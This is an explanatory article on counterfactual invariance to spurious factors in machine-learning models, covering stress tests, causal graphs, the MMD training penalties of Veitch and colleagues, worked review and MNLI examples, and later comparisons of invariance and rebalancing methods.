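# Counterfactual invariance to a spurious factor, and what must be known and measured to achieve it

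## What counterfactual invariance asks of a predictor

A machine-learning model is counterfactually invariant to a factor if its output would have been the same had that factor been different and everything else stayed as it was. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a formal account of what it means for a model to ignore a spurious correlation. Informally, a correlation is spurious when it helps a model predict in the training data but the person building the model thinks it shouldn't matter. The proposal draws on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen, or would have happened, under some change.

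### Stress tests

The simplest examples come from sentiment analysis, in which a model scores how positive a writer's opinion is. If a restaurant review praises "tasty Mexican food", changing "Mexican" to "Indian" should not change the score, because the writer likes the food equally in both versions. Practitioners run the model on both versions to check this, and they call this kind of check a stress test.

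The score often does change. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial by Robyn Speer, builds a sentiment model from standard parts: word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) learned from web pages, and a published list of positive and negative words. The model classified 95% of unseen sentiment words correctly, but it gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the author and readers tried various foods on a sentiment model that had been downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month. Indian food came out positive, while Polish food and barbecue came out almost entirely negative.

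*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the swap into a routine procedure called the invariance test. The tester makes a change that should not change the label, then counts how often the prediction changes. When testers replaced one place name with another in tweets about airlines, the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases, respectively. The test doesn't require correct labels for the tweets, because it only compares a model's outputs with each other.

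Large language models fail comparable tests. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) had several popular open-weight models choose "he" or "she" for people of unstated gender, such as a mechanic who had finished a repair. The researchers then added an earlier sentence containing a pronoun for someone else, such as the mechanic's customer. The customer's gender carries no information about the mechanic's, yet the added pronoun became the most informative of the five features examined about the models' choices, ahead of gender stereotypes about the role. Simple repetition of the earlier pronoun could not explain the effect in 19–52% of cases, depending on the model.

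### The definition

A predictor f is a function that turns an input X (the review) into a guess at a label Y (the writer's sentiment). The spurious factor Z (the restaurant's cuisine) is a variable that influences the input but that the analyst says should not influence the prediction. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, and the effects spread along the arrows.

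The counterfactual input X(z) is what the input would have been if an intervention had set Z to z. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with hospital notes. X is a physician's note, Y is the diagnosis, and Z is the hospital, which has its own house style and boilerplate. X(z) is the note that the same patient, with the same diagnosis, would have had at hospital z, though only one hospital's note ever exists.

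A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely, for all values z and z′.

"Almost surely" allows exceptions only with probability zero. The definition covers all such pairs X(z) and X(z′), while a stress test samples only a few. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the same condition is called counterfactual fairness. Satisfying the condition does not make a predictor accurate, since a predictor that gives every review four stars also satisfies it. An analyst therefore wants the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy the condition.

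When Z changes, not everything else can stay as it was, because whatever Z affects must change too. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's location influenced what the text is about or only its spelling. X(z) is therefore undefined until someone decides what Z affects, and two careful annotators who disagree about that would produce different stress tests.

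The definition is also stricter than equal average predictions across values of Z. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show the difference with two coins in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Z is one fair coin, U is another that nobody sees, and the output is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whether an intervention sets Z to heads or to tails, so the averages are equal. But a counterfactual for a single case holds U fixed, so changing Z always changes the output. A sentiment model could likewise give reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants the same average score even if swapping the cuisine changed the score of every review, as long as the increases and decreases cancelled out.

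The gap also appears in practice. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. An image generator produced 16 versions of each X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. For a model trained on one large data set and tested on another, the yes-or-no decision on a generated version differed from the decision on the real image 14.3% of the time. Averaging the model's probabilities over the 16 versions before deciding changed the original decision for only 6.9% of images.

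Ordinary test scores can miss the problem. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately raised a model's scores for female patients. Doubling that bias from 0.5 to 1 barely changed the usual loss (0.445 to 0.443) but raised the loss averaged over generated versions from 0.724 to 0.771. As Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, results from generated versions are only as reliable as the generator and the causal graph behind it. A generator that blurred the signs of disease while changing a patient's apparent age would make predictions flip even in a model that did not rely on age.

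### How the factor and the label become associated

A model is unlikely to learn to use Z unless Z is associated with the label in the training data, which can happen even when neither influences the other.

In confounding, a common cause produces an association between two variables. Suppose the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and Z is the review's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues imagine that books get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books are also more likely to mark a review as helpful. Positive reviews will then have more votes because of the confounder, product type, even though their sentiment has no effect on the votes.

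Selection is an association that comes from which cases enter the data. Another of their examples is a set of film reviews restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high ratings in the data set, even if genre and rating are unrelated across all films.

These cases all involve conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, if this holds among cases with the same value of C. In the book example, sentiment and votes are associated across the whole shop, but not among book reviews alone if the confounder was the only source of the association. Selection has the opposite effect in the film example, where genre and rating are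 independent across all films but dependent among those that passed the threshold.

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that correlations alone cannot show which associations are spurious, and that identifying them always takes some knowledge of the subject matter. In his toy example of short restaurant reviews, "pizza" usually appears in positive sentences and "sushi" in negative ones. The word "pizza" therefore predicts positive sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in any given sentence would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if writers negate exactly half of their sentences, positive and negative alike, then neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one can reverse it.

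### Two causal graphs

A stress test measures how the *predicted* label changes when Z changes, but the intuition behind it is about the *true* label. Veitch and colleagues therefore have to specify how the true label and the input are generated, which they do with two graphs.

In a causal-direction problem, the input causes the label, as with the helpful votes, which readers cast after reading the text. In an anti-causal problem, the label causes the input. The paper's example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, which the reviewer writes to express an opinion already formed. Here Z is the film's genre, and the stress test replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. In both graphs, Z influences the input, and confounding or selection may link Z to the label.

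Veitch and colleagues then divide the input according to its causal relations with Z and Y. In the table, the topic of the review and the examples for the part tied to both Z and Y come from their paper. The other examples are similar but do not come from the paper.

| Part of the input | Causal-direction: text → helpful votes, Z = sentiment | Anti-causal: star rating → text, Z = genre |
|---|---|---|
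| Unaffected part | Z does not influence it, but it may influence votes: the topic, if sentiment has no bearing on it | The rating influences it and Z does not: praise that would suit any film |
| Part without a causal link to the label | Z influences it, but voters ignore it: a cheerful turn of phrase | Z influences it and the rating does not: stock vocabulary of the genre |
| Part tied to both | Enthusiasm leads to a longer, more detailed review, which earns more votes | An actor's name, if he tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres |

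These parts are abstract, so they need not be identifiable in an actual review, and the same phrase may contribute to several of them. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if its output depends only on the part that Z does not affect. Such a part is guaranteed to exist if Z takes discrete values, such as a list of genres.

Which graph applies depends on how the data were collected. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers a rule of thumb for data in which the text was produced from the label or the label from the text. Whichever came first is typically the cause. By this rule, the same task can be causal or anti-causal in different data sets. In SQuAD, a question-answering data set, annotators started with a text and wrote questions to fit it, so predicting the answer is anti-causal. In Natural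 Questions, the search queries came first and the answers second, so the same task is causal.

The causal direction is less clear for sentiment. Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anti-causal, since the opinion prompted the review. Eisenstein points out that an annotator has to read the review before labeling it, and on that view the text causes the label. The choice matters in practice because the two causal graphs imply different statistical independences, from which Veitch and colleagues derive different training penalties.

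### Purely spurious associations

The part tied to both is where invariance can cost something. Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | unaffected part, Z.

This condition means that once Z and the unaffected part of the input are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Adam Sandler's name violates the condition if its appearance predicts a good film among comedies and a bad one in other genres. Genre influences whether the name appears, so an invariant predictor cannot use this information, however reliable it is. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether such a dependence is spurious in a given application.

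Such cases are probably common in language. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) sort features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model can safely ignore it. The word "not" usually has high necessity and low sufficiency, because it does not determine the label alone, but a human reader could not tell what the sentence claims without it. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the features researchers have called spurious are necessary in this way.

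The simple swap is the wrong test for necessary features, since removing "not" *should* change the prediction. Testers can instead keep the feature and vary its surroundings, but then the result depends on what else they varied. Joshi and colleagues tested whether the language model RoBERTa-large predicts that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share most of their words. Among pairs where it does not follow, the model was right on 56.2% of those in a challenge set built to test this and 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs from the same data set as its training examples. The challenge set also contained constructions that were rare in training, so the lower score does not cleanly measure reliance on shared words.

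### Naming, recording and placing the factor

Applying the definition to a real problem raises three separate questions about Z.

Some spurious factors, such as cuisine and genre, are easy to name. In other problems, an analyst may suspect that a model relies on something it shouldn't but not know what it is.

A factor can be named without being recorded for each example. Feder and colleagues mention dialect, for which the available record might be the writer's location, which matches dialect only roughly. Veitch and colleagues use star ratings as a stand-in for the sentiment of product reviews.

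Determining Z's causal role requires knowing how the data arose. Even a complete record of Z does not show whether the input causes the label, or whether Z and the label are associated through confounding or through selection. A spreadsheet of texts, labels and genres can look the same in every case.

The definition does not require a record of Z. It refers to the inputs that would have existed under other values of Z, which makes sense for any variable that influences the input, measured or not. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, apply the definition unchanged to factors that are unobserved and unknown in advance. Even a perfect record of Z would not let anyone check directly whether a predictor meets the definition, because it would still show each case under only one value of Z. A record matters during training, when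 a developer without counterfactual examples has to rely on the observed data.

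## Product reviews: training with the spurious factor recorded

Veitch and colleagues tested their training method on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. The spurious factor was the review's sentiment. They used the star rating as a proxy for it, counting one or two stars as negative (Z = 0) and four or five as positive (Z = 1).

The first of two prediction problems is causal-direction, and in it a model reads a review and predicts whether it earned many "helpful" votes. In the second, the model predicts whether the product has the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, typically lack. This problem is anti-causal because the kind of product affects what the reviewer writes.

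The researchers then created a strong association between sentiment and label. In both training sets, the label is 1 for 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones. For the category problem, they used selection, keeping a random subset of reviews with these proportions. For the helpfulness problem, they imitated confounding in a simple way by setting separate vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. A model trained in the ordinary way can then raise its accuracy by treating negative sentiment as a sign that a review is helpful, or that it is about clothing.

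### From causal graphs to independence signatures

Since each review exists with only one sentiment, Veitch and colleagues cannot check invariance directly. They instead derive an independence signature, a statistical independence that every counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Their Theorem 3.2 has three parts. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

1. In an anti-causal problem, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
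2. In a causal-direction problem without selection (confounding is allowed), f(X) ⊥ Z.
3. In a causal-direction problem without confounding (selection is allowed), f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious.

The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect. If that part is independent of Z, the prediction must be too. We can tell when that part is independent of Z by applying a set of rules called d-separation to the causal graph.

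Under these rules, associations travel along paths of arrows, in either direction. If A, B and C are neighboring variables on a path and the arrows run through B (A → B → C) or out of it (A ← B → C), an association passes between A and C unless we condition on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B. If both arrows point into B (A → B ← C), an association passes only if we condition on B or on something that B influences.

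In the category problem, every path from the unaffected part to sentiment first goes to the label, along an arrow that points out of the label. The path's two arrows at the label therefore never both point into it, so conditioning on the label closes every path. This holds under both confounding and selection. An invariant predictor's outputs must therefore have the same distribution for positive and negative clothing reviews, and likewise for positive and negative reviews in the other category.

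In the helpfulness problem, the part of the review unaffected by sentiment has an arrow into the label. Without selection, every path from that part to sentiment goes through the label, where a second arrow also points in, either from a common cause or from the part of the review tied to both sentiment and the label. These paths carry no association, so the prediction must be independent of sentiment across all reviews. The researchers' separate vote thresholds don't change this, since they only add another arrow into the label.

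Suppose instead that a review's helpfulness, which is the label, and its sentiment both affected whether it entered the data set. A path then runs from the part of the review that sentiment doesn't affect to the label, then to inclusion, and back to sentiment. Using the data set means conditioning on inclusion, which opens this path and associates that part with sentiment. Conditioning on the label blocks the path because its arrows run through the label. It also opens any path whose arrows meet at the label, but the theorem's two extra conditions exclude those paths. The absence of confounding excludes the path through a common cause, and pure spuriousness is meant to exclude the path through the part of the review tied to both sentiment and the label.

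The pure spuriousness condition holds trivially if the part tied to both Z and the label is an exact copy of Z, even though Z affects the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and rules this case out by also requiring that changing Z would not change the true label.

Fawkes and Evans derive the same signatures another way. They prove that an invariant prediction must be independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, meaning any set of variables that is enough to separate the causal effect of Z from other associations. Their result does not require Z to be discrete, and it gives signatures for graphs other than these two.

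Fairness researchers already knew both independences. When Z is a protected attribute such as race, they call f(X) ⊥ Z demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y equalized odds. The two are usually incompatible. By Theorem 3.2, a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy one or the other, depending on how the data arose.

### The two penalties

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Veitch and colleagues add a second term:

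loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how far the predictions are from the required independence, and λ is the penalty's weight. The researchers trained models with λ between 0 and 128.

Their penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Imagine applying some function to every prediction in two groups and comparing the two averages. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a fixed class can produce. A kernel, which is a formula that scores how similar two values are, determines the class. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a way to estimate the squared MMD from these scores alone:

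MMD² ≈ (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If both groups come from the same distribution, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, so the terms cancel. As *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains, some kernels, including the Gaussian, give an MMD of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The linear kernel compares only averages, so it can also give zero for different distributions that have the same average. Veitch and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and apply it to the logarithms of the model's predicted probabilities.

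Suppose the label and the spurious factor have two values each. Write D(z) for the distribution of the model's predictions among examples with Z = z, and D(z, y) for the distribution among those that also have Y = y. The penalties are then:

marginal penalty = MMD( D(0), D(1) )

conditional penalty = MMD( D(0, 0), D(1, 0) ) + MMD( D(0, 1), D(1, 1) )

The marginal penalty compares predictions for all negative reviews with predictions for all positive ones. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label. The marginal penalty suits causal-direction problems with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits anti-causal problems and problems with selection.

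Training estimates the penalty separately on each batch, which here contained 1,024 reviews. Given the proportions above, and with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each half of the conditional penalty compares about 154 reviews with about 358. With a rarer label or more values of Z, some of these groups would be very small.

### A perfect predictor under each penalty

A small example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Take 1,000 reviews from the category problem, in which the label equals Z in 30% of cases:

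| | Clothing (Y = 1) | Not clothing (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review (Z = 1) | 150 | 350 |
| Negative review (Z = 0) | 350 | 150 |

Suppose the unaffected part of each review is enough to identify the category, and a model uses it to get every answer right, so f = Y. Changing a review's sentiment would never change this model's output, so it is both perfectly accurate and counterfactually invariant.

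Its conditional penalty is zero. Among clothing reviews the model always outputs 1, whatever the sentiment, and among the others it always outputs 0.

Its marginal penalty is not zero, because the model outputs 1 for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. Suppose a Gaussian kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to two equal outputs and 0.61 to two different outputs. Two random outputs from the same group are equal 58% of the time, so their average similarity is 0.835. Two outputs from different groups are equal 42% of the time, so their average similarity is 0.772. The squared MMD is therefore 0.835 + 0.835 − 2 × 0.772 = 0.126, and the MMD is about 0.35.

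To bring this penalty to zero, the model would have to output 1 equally often in both groups, although the correct rates are 30% and 70%. Whatever common rate it used, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 40 percentage points. The groups are the same size, so the model would get at least 20% of all reviews wrong.

The conditional penalty can be just as unsuitable in a causal-direction problem. Suppose half of all reviews discuss a popular topic and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and other reviews always negative, and a review counts as helpful if its topic is popular or it is about a book. A predictor that uses only the topic is invariant to sentiment, and its marginal penalty is zero. But among helpful reviews, every negative one has a popular topic, because it is not about a book, while only half of the positive ones do. The predictor's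 outputs are therefore distributed differently in the two groups, and the conditional penalty is above zero.

### Deleting the sentiment column

Both penalties group predictions by Z, so neither can be computed from the texts, labels and predictions unless Z is also recorded.

The perfect predictor's marginal penalty would be 0.35 if the missing column matched the table above, and zero if sentiment were split evenly within each category. The texts, labels and predictions could be the same in both cases.

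The same is true of the conditional penalty. Suppose a model classifies every non-clothing review correctly but misclassifies 100 of the 500 clothing reviews. If 30 of those errors are among the 150 positive clothing reviews and 70 are among the 350 negative ones, the error rate is 20% in both groups and the penalty is zero. If all 100 are among the positive reviews, the error rates are 67% for positive reviews and 0% for negative ones, and the penalty with the same kernel is about 0.59.

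A human reader could guess the sentiment of most reviews from the text, but those guesses would amount to a new record of Z. When a factor is entirely hidden and has no proxy, Tan and colleagues call identifying a change in its association with the label "mathematically intractable".

### What the method requires

| What the developer needs | In the review problems |
|---|---|
| A named spurious factor | Sentiment |
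| A record of the factor, or of a proxy, for each training example | Star rating |
| The causal direction | Votes follow the text; the product precedes it |
| In a causal-direction problem, whether confounding or selection produced the association | Confounding, imitated with vote thresholds |

The developer needs the record of Z only during training. The finished model takes the text alone, so it can handle reviews that have no star rating. The common cause of Z and the label does not need to be recorded. In the book example, the developer would need to know that some confounder exists, but would not need a column for product type. The method also does not require pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment, or data from several sources.

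The derivation also assumes that nothing outside the graph links the unaffected part of the input to Z, and no column of data can guarantee this. Veitch and colleagues describe this assumption as the main limitation of their work. If a common cause links the two, an invariant predictor can violate the signature, and the penalty will remove information that the model could safely have used. This may well happen in practice, since product type, their own example of a confounder, probably influences both a review's topic and how positive it is. A predictor based only on topic would then give different average outputs for positive and negative reviews, and the marginal penalty would penalize this difference.

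### Two stress tests

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that an invariant model will show the signature. A model can also show the signature without being invariant, so experiments are needed to test whether the penalties make models more invariant. Veitch and colleagues ran two stress tests on versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

For the first test, they added an artificial factor, Z, to the reviews. They took 100,000 reviews, kept the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and labeled each review by whether its star rating was high or low. They drew Z at random for each review. When Z was 1, they added "xxxxx" to the end of "the" (making "thexxxxx") and of one other common word. When Z was 0, they added "yyyyy" instead. They then resampled the reviews so that the label equaled Z in 30% of cases, which left 13,315 for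 training. The star rating influences the text, so the problem is anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one.

The advantage of this artificial design is that it provides exact counterfactuals. The researchers knew everything that Z had done to the text, so they could produce X(1 − z) by swapping the suffixes. With the conditional penalty, the share of reviews whose predicted label changed after the swap fell to 1.4%. The lowest share with the marginal penalty was 2.8%.

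The models in this comparison classified roughly 84–87% of test reviews correctly. The label and Z had the same association as in the worked example above, where full independence from Z limits accuracy to 80%. The marginal penalty can therefore have helped these models only when it was too weak to produce that independence. Stronger marginal penalties also made predictions stable, but they made accuracy very low.

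The second test used the helpfulness and category problems. The researchers had no exact counterfactuals for these problems, so they made approximate ones using lists of positive and negative adjectives. They replaced each listed adjective in a review with a random one from the opposite list, then measured how much the model's predicted probability changed.

In both problems, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the model less sensitive to the swaps. In the category problem, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty. But the differences in that problem were small in absolute terms, with an average change in probability of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for every model. In the helpfulness problem, the average change varied more across models, up to about 0.1.

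The adjective test is more realistic than the suffix test but less exact. Swapping "great" for "terrible" leaves the rest of the review unchanged, but a dissatisfied customer would probably have described different things and written at a different length. A model could pass this test and still rely on signs of sentiment other than adjectives.

The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the researchers changed the association between sentiment and label. Still, these are 2021 results for a single model, and the researchers built the associations into the data.

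### What later work found

Sorting examples by label and factor works only when both take a few distinct values. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kernel-based penalty that also handles continuous factors and factors with many dimensions. In simulations, it brought predictors close to invariance even when the factor had 50 dimensions. On the two kinds of problem that Veitch and colleagues studied, it performed about as well as their method. The developer must still know the causal graph.

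Quinzan and colleagues also argue that the data cannot determine how strong the penalty should be, because a stronger penalty typically trades accuracy for invariance. They advise training a model without the penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up (say, five percentage points), and then searching for the strongest penalty that stays within that limit.

A larger comparison is less encouraging for training penalties in general. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary training with 17 alternatives on three text data sets, two of clinical notes and one of online hate speech. Z was the source of the text, which the developers could see during training but not at test time. Positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and the researchers reversed this in the test data. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination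 of label and source where a model does worst.

| Training method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% |
| MMD penalty on the model's internal features | 58% |
| Adversarial training within each label (CDANN) | 56% |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 64% |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 65% |

This does not directly test the 2021 method. The MMD penalty in the table aligns internal features across sources regardless of label, while the conditional penalty compares predictions among examples with the same label. CDANN is closer to the conditional penalty, since it trains the model so that a second network cannot tell which source an example came from, given its label. But it uses that network instead of the MMD.

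The two methods that did best are also the simplest, and both change the training data until the label and the source are no longer associated. In the example of 1,000 reviews, a developer could discard 200 from each of the two larger cells, leaving 150 in every cell. The perfect predictor would then output 1 for half of the reviews in each sentiment group, and both penalties would be zero. This would discard 40% of the data, and the developer would still need the Z column to know which reviews to remove. Tan and colleagues add that balancing the data becomes much harder when Z has hundreds of values, such as rare illnesses or medications, because the rarest value limits how much data can remain.

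Another approach constructs counterfactual pairs, so it needs no Z column. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that write free-form answers, which have no single label to compare. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of a person mentioned, and marked for each pair whether that difference should affect the answer. Someone therefore still has to name the factor and decide when it is irrelevant.

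They began with a small model that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that did not mention people. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores each answer and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. This training made the answers more helpful, but it also made them differ more between the two versions of a prompt, partly because the reward model scored identical answers differently depending on the race or gender in the prompt.

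Demir and colleagues tested four ways to counteract this. One pushes the average reward to be equal for both versions of a prompt. Like an MMD with a linear kernel, it compares only averages. The variant that scored best on open-ended answers rewrites the answers to one version so that they refer to the person in the other, then scores both sets under the same prompt. This largely cancels out differences in how the reward model scores the two prompts. All four methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

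Their results also depend heavily on the choice of stress test. One of the four methods trained the model to give similar probabilities to each next word under both versions of a prompt. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice benchmarks, but much less well on open-ended ones. The model's answers to the two versions began alike and then diverged as the text went on.

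## Sentence pairs with negation words: performance when the association changes

Veitch and colleagues created the associations in the review data themselves, but they also tested their penalties on an unplanned association in MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). Each example in this data set is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment), or does neither (neutral).

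Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. The label therefore came before the text, and the problem is anti-causal. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and many annotators seem to have done so. These are the counts in the training split used by *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026):

| | No negation word | Negation word |
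|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment or neutral | 134,006 | 3,513 |

Pairs with a negation word are contradictions 76% of the time, compared with 30% for the other pairs. A model can therefore gain accuracy by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, whatever the two sentences mean.

### Reading the factor off the text

MNLI has no column for negation, so Veitch and colleagues computed one, setting Z to 1 if the text contained any of a small set of negation words. This makes Z a function of the input, but the definition of counterfactual invariance requires a variable that influences the input. They therefore treated the computed column as a proxy for a hidden variable, whether the writer intended to use negation.

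The difference affects the counterfactual. Suppose the first sentence is "The man is asleep" and the second is "The man is not asleep". Deleting "not" would turn a contradiction into an entailment. But if the writer had been given the same label and had not intended to use negation, the second sentence might have been "The man is awake". An invariant predictor has to give the same answer for "not asleep" and "awake". It can use "not" to interpret the sentence, as long as the word doesn't affect the answer in any other way.

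The proxy is imperfect, because a writer can also negate without a listed word, as in "He failed to arrive".

### Accuracy in the worst group

Veitch and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy across the six groups formed by three labels and two values of Z. The conditional penalty, which compares predictions among examples with the same label, raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only a little. The marginal penalty, which compares predictions regardless of label, did no better than ordinary training. This fits the theory, since the conditional penalty is the right one for an anti-causal problem. The results appear only as plots, in which models with overall accuracies of roughly 75–82% have worst-group accuracies of roughly 50–75%.

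When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair. Such a model is perfectly invariant, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every example of the other two labels.

Another difficulty is that some groups are rare. The smallest group in the table's data has 1,521 pairs, so a random batch of 1,024 would contain about eight. The conditional penalty would have to compare predictions for those eight with predictions for about 335 pairs that have the same label but no negation word. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) reports a similar problem in a task where an ordinary network used sex as a shortcut. The conditional penalty measured during training did not reliably indicate its value on test data. A marginal penalty computed on reweighted examples was more stable and produced fairer and more robust models.

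*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports more recent results for models trained on MNLI. It tests them on HANS, a challenge set for a different shortcut, which is to predict entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words. With ordinary training, BERT reached 52% accuracy on HANS, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, reached 74%. One correction method raised these figures to 65% and 79%.

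Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether the models relied on patterns that were associated with the labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, which is close to the counterfactual in the definition. In a check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their label. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A strong association in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

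Tan and colleagues used MNLI with a different spurious factor, the genre of the text. As in their other experiments, rebalancing the training data helped consistently, while most invariance methods brought small and inconsistent gains.

### Causally compatible data

Worst-group accuracy gives some idea of how a model will do on new data. If accuracy within each group stays the same, then accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average, which cannot be lower than the worst group's. Counterfactual invariance comes with a different guarantee, and Veitch and colleagues begin by defining which new data it covers. They call the training distribution P and a new distribution Q *causally compatible* if:

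- the same causal graph describes both;
- each label is equally common in both, so P(Y) = Q(Y);
- they differ only in the distribution of the confounder, in the rule that selects which cases enter the data, or in both.

For example, books might be rare in the training data and common in later data, or a developer might train on frequently reviewed films, then make predictions for all films. These changes can strengthen, remove or reverse the association between Z and the label, but they don't change how a reviewer's opinion shapes the review.

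The condition on label frequencies is needed because a change in them affects predictions even when no spurious factor exists. Suppose a feature that Z does not influence appears in 60% of contradictions and 20% of other pairs. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, a pair with this feature has a 60% chance of being a contradiction. If only a tenth are, the chance is 25%. A model that had learned the first figure would greatly overestimate the chance of contradiction on the new data, even if it were invariant to negation. The condition is hard to meet in practice because events that change an association often change the label frequencies too.

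### When the best invariant predictor stays the best

Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 concerns the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest average loss on the training distribution, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. This predictor also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution, provided that one of these conditions holds:

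1. The problem is anti-causal.
2. The problem is causal-direction, there is no confounding (selection is allowed), and the association is purely spurious.
3. The problem is causal-direction, there is no selection (confounding is allowed), the association is purely spurious, and the unaffected part of the input has an additive effect on the label.

The developer needs no examples from the new distribution.

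The proof of the anti-causal case is short. Write W for the unaffected part of the input.

1. An invariant predictor uses only W. Under either loss, the best prediction from W is the average label among cases with that value of W, written E[Y | W]. For a yes-or-no label, this is the probability of "yes".
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each label given W depends on only two things: how common each label is, P(Y), and how W is distributed among cases with each label, P(W | Y).
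3. P(Y) is the same in both distributions by definition.
4. P(W | Y) is also the same. In the anti-causal graph, W is connected to the confounder and to the selection rule only through the label. Among cases with the same label, a change in either of them leaves W's distribution as it was.

The best prediction from W is therefore the same in both distributions. Steps 3 and 4 also imply the stronger result that *every* invariant predictor has exactly the same average loss on the new data as on the training data, because W and the label have the same joint distribution in both. Tan and colleagues state their version of the theorem in this form.

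Much the same argument covers the causal-direction case with selection. Confounding is harder because the confounder can change how W relates to the label. Suppose W is whether a product review mentions the price. Book buyers find a review helpful exactly when it leaves out the price, and other buyers find it helpful exactly when it mentions the price. Half of the reviews in each category mention the price. If 80% of the training reviews are for books, a review that leaves out the price is helpful 80% of the time, and one that mentions it is helpful 20% of the time. If only 20% of later reviews are for books, these figures swap. Half of all reviews are helpful in both data sets, so the two can be causally compatible. Yet the rule that best predicts helpfulness from W in the training data is right 80% of the time there and 20% of the time in the later data.

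Additive effects exclude such interactions. The condition is that

Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise,

where U is the confounder, g and h are any two functions, and the noise averages zero whatever W is. W and U are independent in this graph, so

E[Y | W] = g(W) + E[h(U)].

A new mix of products doesn't change the best prediction. Only the last term, which is the same for every review, could depend on the mix, and it stays fixed because the average label and the average of g(W) don't change. The average label is the same in both distributions by definition, and the average of g(W) is the same because the confounder doesn't affect W. The prediction's average loss may still change, since h(U) can become more or less variable.

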